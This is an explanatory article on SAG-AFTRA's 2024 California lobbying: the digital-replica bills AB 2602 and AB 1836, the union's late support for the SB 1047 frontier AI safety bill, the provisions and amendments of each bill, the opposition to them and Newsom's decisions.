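# SAG-AFTRA's 2024 California lobbying for SB 1047 and the digital-replica bills

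## The union, the three bills and how California bills are lobbied

The Screen Actors Guild–American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA) is the main union of film and television performers in the United States. In 2024 it lobbied on three California bills about artificial intelligence (AI). Two of them, AB 2602 and AB 1836, dealt with digital replicas, which are computer-generated, highly realistic representations readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or likeness. The union proposed both bills and led the lobbying for them. The third, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Other groups proposed it, and the union urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom signed the two replica bills at the union's headquarters on 17 September 2024 and vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September.

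SAG-AFTRA says it has 160,000 members. Actors are the best known, but the union also represents broadcast journalists, announcers, DJs, dancers, puppeteers, recording artists, stunt performers and voiceover artists. Day to day, it negotiates minimum pay and conditions with studios, record labels and broadcasters, and collects residuals, the payments performers receive when a company reuses their work. It also has a Government Affairs and Public Policy department, and *Here are the bills the union is supporting*, a late 2023 article in SAG-AFTRA's magazine, called lobbying for legislation "an important function of the union". The union had lobbied in Sacramento, the state capital, before 2024. Variety's *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing 'Deep Fake' Videos* covered its 2019 campaign for AB 602, on sexually explicit deepfakes. Drescher (2022), then the union's president, wrote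 to Assemblymember Ash Kalra in support of AB 2926, a bill against contracts that keep actors and recording artists from other work for long periods.

### The 2023 strike and its AI terms

AI became a central issue for the union during its 118-day strike against the film and television studios, from 14 July to 9 November 2023. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers bargained for the studios. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024), an analysis of the later bill, reports that the union feared a studio proposal to take performers' consent to replicas at "initial employment", which could let a studio reuse a scanned face or voice elsewhere without paying again. As the strike began, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, alleged that the studios wanted to pay background actors (extras) for one day and then use their likenesses indefinitely. The Alliance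 denied this, saying its proposal covered only the film for which a studio had hired the actor. The Los Angeles Times' *AI, raises and streaming bonuses* (2023) reports that the language on generative AI was a major sticking point in the final stage of the talks.

The resulting contract, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), sets rules for consent and pay when producers use digital replicas. A producer who wants to scan a performer must normally give 48 hours' notice, obtain consent in a passage that the performer signs or initials separately, and treat the session as work. Using the replica in new material also requires consent, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The producer estimates in good faith how many days the performer would have needed to play the scenes, and pays for those days at the performer's daily rate or the union minimum, whichever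 is higher. So if a production hires an actor for one day and uses a replica for scenes that would have taken four more, it owes five days' pay, plus any residuals that the extra scenes would have earned. It owes nothing extra if the actor's guaranteed salary would already have covered the work.

The union contract's consent rule is looser than Crabtree-Ireland described. The Los Angeles Times' *A 7% wage increase, new AI protections and other highlights* (2023) quoted Crabtree-Ireland as saying that consent, with limited exceptions, "cannot be at the front end, it has to be at use". But for the film the performer is working on, the producer may put the consent in the employment contract itself, if it is conspicuous and the performer signs it separately. Only reuse in another project requires fresh consent and separate bargaining, and even then a producer may ask at the outset about a named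 set of films, such as a trilogy.

Background actors won similar consent rights, and studios may not use replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract requires. Other terms are weaker. If a producer builds a replica without the performer's participation, the contract requires consent and bargaining but sets no minimum price, and it exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as parody and docudrama. For "synthetic performers", invented figures who resemble no identifiable person, the studios agreed only to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. They agreed to meet and discuss payment, "if any", for performances used to train AI systems, but did not commit to paying. If a studio misuses a replica, the performer can take the claim to arbitration but can recover only money. Some members, including the actor Justine Bateman, thought these protections were inadequate,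 but about 78% of those voting ratified the contract in December 2023.

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, for the work it covers. This one, with a term to 30 June 2026, did not protect actors on non-union productions. Announcing AB 2602 in his office's *Assemblymember Kalra, SAG-AFTRA Introduce New Bill on Generative AI in Performer Contracts* (2024), Assemblymember Ash Kalra said that voice actors in audiobooks and video games still lacked such safeguards. Legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024) that non-union performers, who may have no agent negotiating for them, are especially likely to sign away rights to their replicas without knowing it. The contract also required producers to ask a dead performer's estate before using a replica, but that requirement did not bind companies outside the contract.

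A statute could cover all these cases, and the union began working on one before the strike ended. Late in the 2023 session, Kalra replaced the text of an existing bill, AB 459, with a first version of what became AB 2602.

### From author to governor

Only a legislator can introduce a bill in California, and that legislator is called the bill's author. The idea often comes from someone else. In Sacramento, a "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes a bill, often helps draft it and leads the lobbying for it. In most American politics the word means the legislator, and the union's own people sometimes use it that way. In a 2025 statement quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*, Sean Astin, by then the union's president, called two state senators the "sponsors" of a later pair of bills and thanked union staff for their work to "help draft,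 promote and lobby". A support position is a group's formal endorsement of a bill it did not sponsor, and can consist of a single letter.

Letters and legislative documents show which bills the union sponsored. Drescher headed her 2022 letter to Kalra "AB 2926—SPONSOR" and thanked him for "authoring" the bill. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee printed "(sponsor)" beside the union's name in the list of AB 2602's supporters, and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office (2024) did the same for AB 1836, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote. The California Labor Federation co-sponsored AB 2602 with the union, according to *Assemblymember Kalra's AB 2602 to Protect Performers from Digital AI Replicas Signed* (Assemblymember Ash Kalra's office, 2024). SAG-AFTRA did not sponsor SB 1047, whose sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode. The wording of the two replica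 bills, but not that of SB 1047, is therefore fair evidence of what SAG-AFTRA wanted from the state.

AB 2602 makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and binds a performer who had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. With some exceptions, AB 1836 forbids making or distributing a digital replica of a dead performer in a film, programme or sound recording without prior consent from whoever controls the rights.

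AB 2602 illustrates the process. Kalra introduced it on 14 February 2024. It went first to policy committees in the Assembly, the lower house, where staff analyse a bill, list its supporters and opponents, and often propose amendments. Much of the lobbying over wording happens at this stage. In April the privacy committee's amendments incorporated many requests from the Motion Picture Association, the studios' lobby. An appropriations committee then considered the cost to the state, and the full Assembly passed the bill 62–0 on 22 May. The bill then went through the same steps in the Senate, which passed it 37–1 on 27 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). Because the Senate had changed the text, the bill returned to the Assembly floor the next day for a final vote.

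A bill's sponsor is expected to appear at its hearings. On 2 July Jodi Long, president of the union's Los Angeles local, testified for AB 1836 before the Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved it 11–0, according to SAG-AFTRA. The choice of legislators to author the bills probably helped too. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly privacy committee that heard Kalra's bill. Kalra chaired the Assembly Judiciary Committee, one of the two committees to which the Assembly first referred Bauer-Kahan's bill, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page.

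Once both houses agree on a text, the lobbying moves to the governor's office, and the governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. SAG-AFTRA says its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, pressed the case for the replica bills there. Newsom had until 30 September to act. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him as the session closed.

### What SB 1047 would have done

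State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. Frontier models are among the most capable and costly AI models of their time. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also applied to developers who further trained a covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

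The bill defined the developer's main duties in terms of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably severe harms to public safety and security. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

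Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The core of the bill was a written safety and security protocol, also required before training. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would apply and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Annual outside audits would have started in 2026, and developers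 would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" and allowed the Attorney General to sue those who did not. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Courts could also have awarded damages and issued injunctions.

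SB 1047's whistleblower section barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and it protected warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. It also required developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

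None of these duties concerned performers' voices, likenesses or jobs. Under SB 1047, replacing an entire cast with digital replicas would not have been a critical harm, and the developer of the underlying model would have owed the actors nothing. The bill also provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, for academics, for the AI industry and for the open-source community. It reserved no seats for workers or artists. The union's support for SB 1047 therefore did not come from the kind of direct interest it had in the other two bills.

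SB 1047 also had a harder time getting through the Legislature. The Senate approved an early version 32–1 on 21 May. That version would have created a new state body to oversee developers, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). In mid-August Wiener, responding to advice from industry, dropped that body, removed the penalty of perjury and softened the duty on developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. Only one senator voted against AB 2602 that week. Bill-tracking pages at LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, and FastDemocracy, *AB 2602*, show that the two bills reached the governor half an hour apart on the same afternoon.

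### Timeline

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1836 |
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 14 February | Kalra introduces AB 2602 |
| 21 May | Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1 |
| 22 May | Assembly passes AB 2602, 62–0 |
| 2 July | Senate Judiciary Committee hears AB 2602 and AB 1836 |
| 27 August | Senate passes AB 2602, 37–1, and AB 1836 later the same week |
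| 28 August | Assembly passes the amended SB 1047, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate gives SB 1047 its final approval, 30–9 |
| 9 September | AB 2602 and SB 1047 go to the governor |
| 17 September | Newsom signs AB 2602 and AB 1836 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a day before his deadline |

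## The digital-replica bills: what the union wanted and what critics objected to

In 2023, SAG-AFTRA and the California Labor Federation, whose member unions represent 2.3 million workers, sponsored AB 459, the forerunner of AB 2602. It stalled in the Senate Rules Committee. In February 2024 they and Assemblymember Ash Kalra started again with AB 2602, to allow what Kalra's office called "a timely and thorough discussion". They were targeting contract language. The federation told legislators that artists had unknowingly signed away replica rights in clauses that looked like standard copyright or advertising terms. In an example Kalra's office gave the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the performer consented to the use of their voice, "actual or simulated", for no extra pay, in all media, "throughout the universe and in perpetuity".

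### When a replica clause fails under AB 2602

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), a replica clause is unenforceable only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The clause lets a digital replica do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
2. The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The performer had no lawyer who negotiated the replica rights and got the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed or initialled document, and no union whose contract expressly addresses digital replicas.

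Under the enacted wording, a clause fails only if it meets "all of the following conditions", so it survives if it either describes the uses specifically or the performer had proper representation. Several accounts of the law suggest otherwise. In announcing the signing, SAG-AFTRA wrote that AB 2602 prohibits replica clauses unless they describe the intended uses "and the individual was represented by legal counsel or a labor union", which implies more protection than the law gives performers. Kalra's office also described representation as something the bill guaranteed. The privacy committee's staff wrote in one passage that a specific clause would fail without representation, which contradicted their own summary of the bill.

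Suppose an audiobook publisher hires a non-union voice actor to narrate a novel, under a contract with the "throughout the universe" clause, and in 2026 uses a clone of the actor's voice to narrate the sequel. If the actor signed without a lawyer, the clause meets all three conditions and the publisher cannot rely on it for the sequel. If a lawyer negotiated the replica rights and the actor initialled clearly stated terms, the clause is enforceable despite its breadth. A lawyer who only read the contract might not be enough, because the law requires one who "negotiated on behalf of the individual". If the actor signed alone but the clause named the sequel and the language of the recording, it would probably count as reasonably specific and be enforceable.

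Even if an actor wins this argument, the rest of the contract stays in force, including any promise to work exclusively for that publisher. AB 2602 sets no fine or damages, so an actor who wanted money would need a claim under another law. AB 2602 also allows a vague clause where the use fits the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording, so the publisher could probably use the clone to fix a mispronounced word in the first novel.

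AB 2602 can apply to contracts that performers signed years ago, as long as the replica's performance is new. This raised a constitutional question because the federal and state constitutions both restrict laws that substantially impair contracts. The privacy committee's staff expected the bill to survive a challenge. They reasoned that the parties to an old contract probably never expected a stock phrase about a "simulated" likeness to make the performer obsolete, and that courts usually accept such a law if it serves a legitimate public purpose.

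### How AB 2602 lost its opponents

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to language that made the bill retroactive, and Kalra limited it to new performances from 1 January 2025. The Motion Picture Association objected more broadly, accusing the bill's backers of trying to "legislate a subject of collective bargaining" and override the contract that had just ended the strike. This objection was weak for SAG-AFTRA's own productions, since the bill already exempted performers whose union contract covered replicas. But the bill did extend the strike's gains to people the union had not bargained for on non-union work, as its sponsors wanted.

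Kalra responded by borrowing language from the contract. His earlier text had required a clause to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses". The April amendments replaced this with the contract's test, a "reasonably specific description", and dropped a requirement that the lawyer put the replica licence in a standalone agreement. By June the bill also included the contract's exception for uses in keeping with the original recording.

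These changes worked, and the bill had received no timely opposition when the Senate Judiciary Committee took it up on 2 July. The record labels' lobby, the Recording Industry Association of America, supported it. Assemblymember Kalra's office later thanked both industry groups for their "feedback" in *Assemblymember Kalra’s AB 2602 to Protect Performers from Digital AI Replicas*. A last set of amendments, which LegiScan dates to 23 August, removed sampling, remixing and authorised remastering from the definition of a digital replica. The Senate then passed the bill 37–1.

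### AB 1836 and an argument left over from 1999

AB 1836 amended California's right of publicity for the dead, which lets heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years after death. The Legislature created the right in 1984 but exempted "expressive works" such as films, television programmes, books and songs. Committee staff gave the example that a company needed permission from a dead celebrity's estate to print the celebrity's face on a T-shirt, but a filmmaker could portray the same person in a historical film without asking. By 2024 the exemption arguably also let a producer create a whole new performance by a dead actor without paying the family.

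The Screen Actors Guild, one of SAG-AFTRA's two predecessors, had tried to close this gap 25 years earlier. The committee analyses of AB 1836 collected by the news organisation CalMatters describe the episode. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Fred Astaire's widow, Robyn, against a company that had used clips of him in dance-lesson videos. She and the Guild then sponsored a bill to abolish the exemption. An amended version would have required consent before anyone digitally altered a dead celebrity's image to make a new performance. The studios called this requirement too broad, and legislators removed it.

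Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024), anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film, programme or sound recording needs prior consent. The term covers people whose identity had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died. Consent comes from whoever received the rights by will or contract. If nobody did, it comes from the surviving spouse, children and grandchildren, or from the parents if none of them survive, and those consenting must together hold more than half of the rights. Heirs cannot recover damages for any use that took place before they registered their claim with the Secretary of State.

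A violator owes $10,000 or the rights holder's actual loss, whichever is greater. The law exempts news, public affairs and sports coverage, as well as comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works may use a replica to portray the person as themselves, even with some fictionalisation, unless the maker deliberately misleads viewers into thinking it is an authentic recording. The law also exempts fleeting or incidental uses, and advertisements for exempt works.

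The amendment left in place an older subdivision of the same statute that limits liability to uses in products, merchandise, goods and services, or in selling them. The statute generally does not count films and songs as any of these, so a defendant could argue that the new right has no effect. A court would probably resist a reading that made the whole amendment pointless, but the Legislature could have prevented the argument with a few words.

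### The union's case and the free-speech objection

In its letter on AB 1836, the union argued that families should have an "absolute right" to allow or forbid replicas of a dead performer in expressive works. It warned that without the bill, relatives could not say, "No, they did not want this, please stop." It also said living members "must compete in a marketplace saturated with the digital clones of the deceased". In July, Jodi Long gave the Senate Judiciary Committee what Crabtree-Ireland called "compelling personal testimony" for the bill.

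Committee staff illustrated the problem with an hour-long comedy special that a media company had made using an AI imitation of George Carlin, who died in 2008. His estate sued, partly under the right of publicity, and the company agreed to take the special down. The case showed that unauthorised replicas of the dead were already appearing. It is weaker evidence that existing law was inadequate, since the estate got what it wanted without AB 1836. However, because the case settled, it does not show who would have won in court.

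The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposed AB 1836 on principle. It argued that the bill would extend publicity rights to uses unrelated to products or advertising, and would benefit only people hoping to "grow rich" from the identities of the dead. It also objected to wording that covered any replica use "related to the work performed by the deceased personality while living". Bauer-Kahan removed that wording in April, but staff were still quoting the objection in August.

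For the studios, the free-speech question depended largely on which test a court would apply. They cited *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), in which a federal appeals court rejected an army sergeant's right-of-publicity claim over the film *The Hurt Locker*. The court treated the right as a restriction on the content of speech, which survives only if it serves a compelling public interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The Motion Picture Association argued that the state had no compelling interest in protecting dead performers, since American law does not recognise defamation of the dead.

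The bill's supporters preferred the "transformative use" test, which the California Supreme Court adopted in 2001 in ruling against an artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges. Courts applying the test consider whether a work adds significant creative elements or mainly trades on a celebrity's likeness. A state appeals court later used it to reject a free-speech defence of a video game with lifelike avatars of the band No Doubt, even though players could make the avatars perform in outer space. A realistic replica of a dead actor, performing as the actor did in life, seems closer to those avatars than to a film about a private citizen.

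Assembly staff reasoned this way and thought the bill would likely survive a challenge. They acknowledged that lower courts have struggled to apply the test to films, where the celebrity may be a small part of a large original work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024) was more cautious and called the case law "at best, uncertain".

### Which objections Bauer-Kahan met

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1836 with a broad definition of a replica and no exceptions written for replicas. She then narrowed it in stages.

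| Amended text (2024) | Concern | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | The bill covered too much protected speech, and the studios wanted it limited to "highly realistic" replicas | Limits the bill to replicas that a layperson could not readily tell from the real person, and adds exceptions for news, parody and other uses |
| 3 July | The exceptions applied only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protected the use, so filmmakers might have to prove this in court | Deletes that condition and expressly allows some fictionalisation in biographical works |
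| 15 August | Assembly staff had suggested exempting remastering, to avoid a conflict with federal copyright law | Adopts the definition in the NO FAKES Act, a pending federal bill on replicas, and excludes sampling, remixing and authorised remastering |

The July change was a real concession by the union's side. The sponsors had wanted to keep the deleted condition because they believed it would stop studios and record labels from dismissing an estate's claim just by pointing to the list of exceptions. Assembly staff considered the condition "largely meaningless" in law, because the First Amendment applies whether or not a statute mentions it. The August text also helped the labels by letting a company with an exclusive contract for a musician's recordings bring a claim itself.

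By late April the Motion Picture Association objected only to that First Amendment condition. The association was still on the official list of opponents on 15 August but was off it by 20 August. Variety reported that it had become neutral on both replica bills after amendments to protect free speech and standard post-production techniques.

The technology industry got much less of what it wanted. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Commerce wanted only people who knowingly or intentionally misused a replica to be liable. Bauer-Kahan did not add a knowledge requirement, so a website that unwittingly hosted an unauthorised replica could face a claim for making it available. All three groups stayed opposed, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Media Coalition.

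That remaining opposition may help explain why AB 1836 met more resistance in its final votes than AB 2602. The Assembly had passed it 59–0 in May. On 31 August the Senate approved it 32–4, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 57–8 the same day. Both margins were still wide. The organised opponents with the most to lose from AB 2602 had dropped their objections before its final vote, and the studios had also dropped theirs to AB 1836.

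### The signing and the laws that followed

Newsom signed both bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, almost certainly on Tuesday 17 September. The enacted texts of both laws record that he approved them and that they were filed with the Secretary of State that day, and KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024) gives the same date for the ceremony. *A Message From Los Angeles Local President Jodi Long* dates the ceremony to Monday 16 September, but Long was writing weeks later. The web address of the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Governor Newsom Signs AB 1836 to Protect Deceased Performers from AI Exploitation* also carries the earlier date, though her staff may have prepared the announcement a day early. No court decision applying either law appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

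In October 2025 the union welcomed Newsom's signing of SB 683, another law protecting performers' likenesses, TheWrap reported. Its next bill dealt with "synthetic performers," which companies invent and which resemble no real person. Neither AB 2602 nor AB 1836 covers them, because a digital replica must be identifiable as a particular person. The strike contract had done little about them either.

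SB 1050 requires advertisements with AI-generated performers to disclose clearly that the performers are synthetic. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050*, a violation would count as false advertising. SAG-AFTRA was again the sponsor, and the bill's author was Senator Angelique Ashby, who had presented AB 1836 on the Senate floor. New York already had a similar law, as Jablon and Malouf (2026) noted in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*.

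Many of the 2024 opponents also opposed SB 1050, and it was amended, as the 2024 bills had been. The Motion Picture Association, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all opposed the bill unless Ashby amended it. An early version suggested wording such as "no human performer is depicted". Later changes made the disclosure rules less prescriptive and extended them to audio advertisements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050*. The advertising industry still opposed the bill, arguing that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). The Legislature passed the bill on 31 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 16 September, as announced in the Governor of California's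 *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026).

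## The campaign for SB 1047 and the veto

SAG-AFTRA had worked on AB 2602 and AB 1836 from the beginning, but it joined the campaign for SB 1047 late. The first clear evidence of its support dates from September 2024, when the Legislature had passed the bill and Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

### When the union joined

The union's Government Affairs and Public Policy department keeps a list of AI legislation. The version of 20 August 2024, SAG-AFTRA's *GAPP AI Bills Report* (2024), has 19 entries, three of them from California: the two replica bills and AB 1831, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. SB 1047 is absent, although the Senate had passed it in May and the Assembly would vote on it eight days later. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reported in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, an article for the technology news site The Verge,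 that the union had added the bill by 24 September. It was still on the 2 December version, after the veto. The list is indirect evidence, because it summarises bills without giving the union's position on them, and its summary of SB 1047 is neutral.

Legislative records also suggest that SAG-AFTRA was late to support SB 1047. In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed about 40 supporters of the bill, including a council of the Iron Workers union, but not SAG-AFTRA. In June the staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee listed the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) as a supporter, but again not SAG-AFTRA. SAG-AFTRA could still have registered support with a later committee in July or August, but if it did, it left SB 1047 off its own list of bills.

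On 10 September the union posted on X, asking its members to support the bill. The next day Lovely published the union's letter to Newsom in The Verge, along with letters from the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women. His report doesn't date the union's letter, but the union probably wrote it in the two weeks after the Legislature's final vote on 29 August.

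### The union's letter

In the letter, the union described the bill's main purpose, which was to make developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of bioweapons. It then wrote that "SAG-AFTRA knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses," citing deepfake pornography made without performers' consent and the theft of their likenesses. It concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect "our members and the public", and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

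This was an argument by analogy, since SB 1047 would have done nothing about deepfake pornography or stolen likenesses. A performer's experience of either better supports the narrower point that companies had released AI tools before anyone had dealt with foreseeable misuse, but it is not evidence that an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

The union had already backed rules based on that point. According to its August list, it signed an open letter, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain". The letter called on governments to make software developers prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and to hold them liable if users could get around the safeguards too easily. SB 1047 applied a similar principle to much larger harms by making the developer of a model partly responsible for what other people did with it.

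Lovely wrote that SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside the union's own industry that it had strongly backed. This is roughly right, though AB 1831 was not specifically about performers either. That bill dealt with sexual deepfakes, a long-standing concern of the union, and there is no sign that the union ran a comparable campaign for it.

### What the union added to the coalition

The Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill through its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In the spring, most of the listed supporters besides the three sponsors were AI safety organisations and small technology companies. Opponents used this against the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism (EA). The EA movement gives much of its attention to the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Garry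 Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporters linked to the movement.

By September, the bill had the support of the SEIU, which had nearly two million members nationally, and the Latino Community Foundation. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, also supported it. More than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that the most powerful models might soon pose "severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported the bill.

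NOW and Fund Her had reasons closer to SAG-AFTRA's. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women, and told Lovely that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Both groups compared AI with social media, which they thought lawmakers had regulated too late. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' advocacy group, made a similar complaint in its letter to Newsom of 17 September, which said that parents were "always playing catch up". Two days later a group of organisations asked him to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to publish information about their training data, in a letter that the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) posted on its website.

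SAG-AFTRA brought the campaign famous members, several with personal ties to Newsom, and a history of dealing with harm that AI had already caused. Its support also made it harder to dismiss the bill as the project of one intellectual movement. But the union was not the first to support the bill, was much smaller than the SEIU, and had no technical expertise to compare with Hinton's. Its support also came too late to affect the votes in the Legislature, unless it had lobbied privately before September.

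### The open letter from Hollywood

On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. A person in contact with the celebrities told Lovely anonymously that one of the signatories wrote it. The letter was separate from the union's, but the union's president, chief negotiator and secretary-treasurer signed it, as did 12 members of its national board.

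The signatories thanked Newsom for the replica laws he had signed a week earlier, but wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." Their technical case relied on warnings from AI company employees. The Los Angeles Times (2024) quoted their complaint that the bill's "billionaire opponents" dismissed such concerns "as fantastical".

They also made a political appeal: "We are your supporters. We voted for you." Some had supported Newsom in other ways too. The director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Mark Hamill, Alyssa Milano and Shonda Rhimes were among those who had opposed the 2021 attempt to recall him. Jane Fonda had campaigned with him against oil drilling.

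Sean Astin, then a board member, sent Newsom his own letter the same day. He argued that the state still needed SB 1047, even with the replica laws and the dozens of other AI bills on Newsom's desk, because no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them.

At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill before the open letter appeared, among them Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo and Piper Perabo. The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" but thought the industry's billionaires were creating real risks. According to the Daily Dot, Ruffalo warned that AI could aid terrorist attacks, "steal jobs" and create deepfakes. SB 1047 addressed only the first of these harms. The bill's sponsors offered talking points and draft scripts to people willing to make videos, so the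 number of posts is weak evidence of how much the wider membership cared.

Jason George, a board member who had helped negotiate the 2023 strike settlement, gave Lovely a simpler explanation for the members' interest: "We're the canaries in the coal mine." Generative AI had affected performers early, and he thought this had made them more alert to what might follow.

### The case against the bill

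Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote letters opposing SB 1047. Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, as did the state and national chambers of commerce. Eight of Newsom's fellow Democrats in California's congressional delegation, including Ro Khanna, also objected to it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Several prominent researchers opposed it too, among them Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

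Opponents' most basic objection was that the bill regulated developers rather than users who do harm. Nguyen reported for the Associated Press that Meta and Google wanted rules aimed at those who use AI to do harm. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that liability should rest with a user who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee every misuse.

This objection was strongest for models that other people can modify. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone download the model and train it further. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for modified copies unless the extra training was very extensive. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety on those terms. They cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins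 to change after 50 to 100 new training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The developer would therefore have had to answer for releasing a model that a stranger could alter very cheaply.

Wiener's amendments reduced this problem but did not remove it. They softened the developer's duty to reasonable care and narrowed the ban on releasing risky models. The ban had earlier applied where there was an unreasonable risk that a model or a modified copy "can cause or enable" critical harm, and the final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable". But a company that published its model's weights would still have been unable to monitor users and cut them off, unlike one that kept the model on its own servers.

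Critics also disputed the use of size as a measure of danger. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, and that any threshold would be obsolete within a year. Wiener replied that average performance rises predictably with the computing power used in training, so it made sense to start testing models larger than any yet built. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same computing threshold. But the critics were right that the bill left a gap, because no state agency could have lowered its cost threshold. Assembly staff acknowledged that the Legislature might have to change the law if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

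On economic grounds, opponents argued that developers would leave the state or fall behind. Google said the bill would make California one of the least favourable places in the world for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Other opponents predicted that the United States would lose its lead to China. Wiener answered that the bill covered any qualifying company that did business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their head offices. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the threats to leave "just theater". His view carried some weight because SB 1047 would probably have applied to Anthropic. After criticising an earlier draft and winning amendments, the company wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

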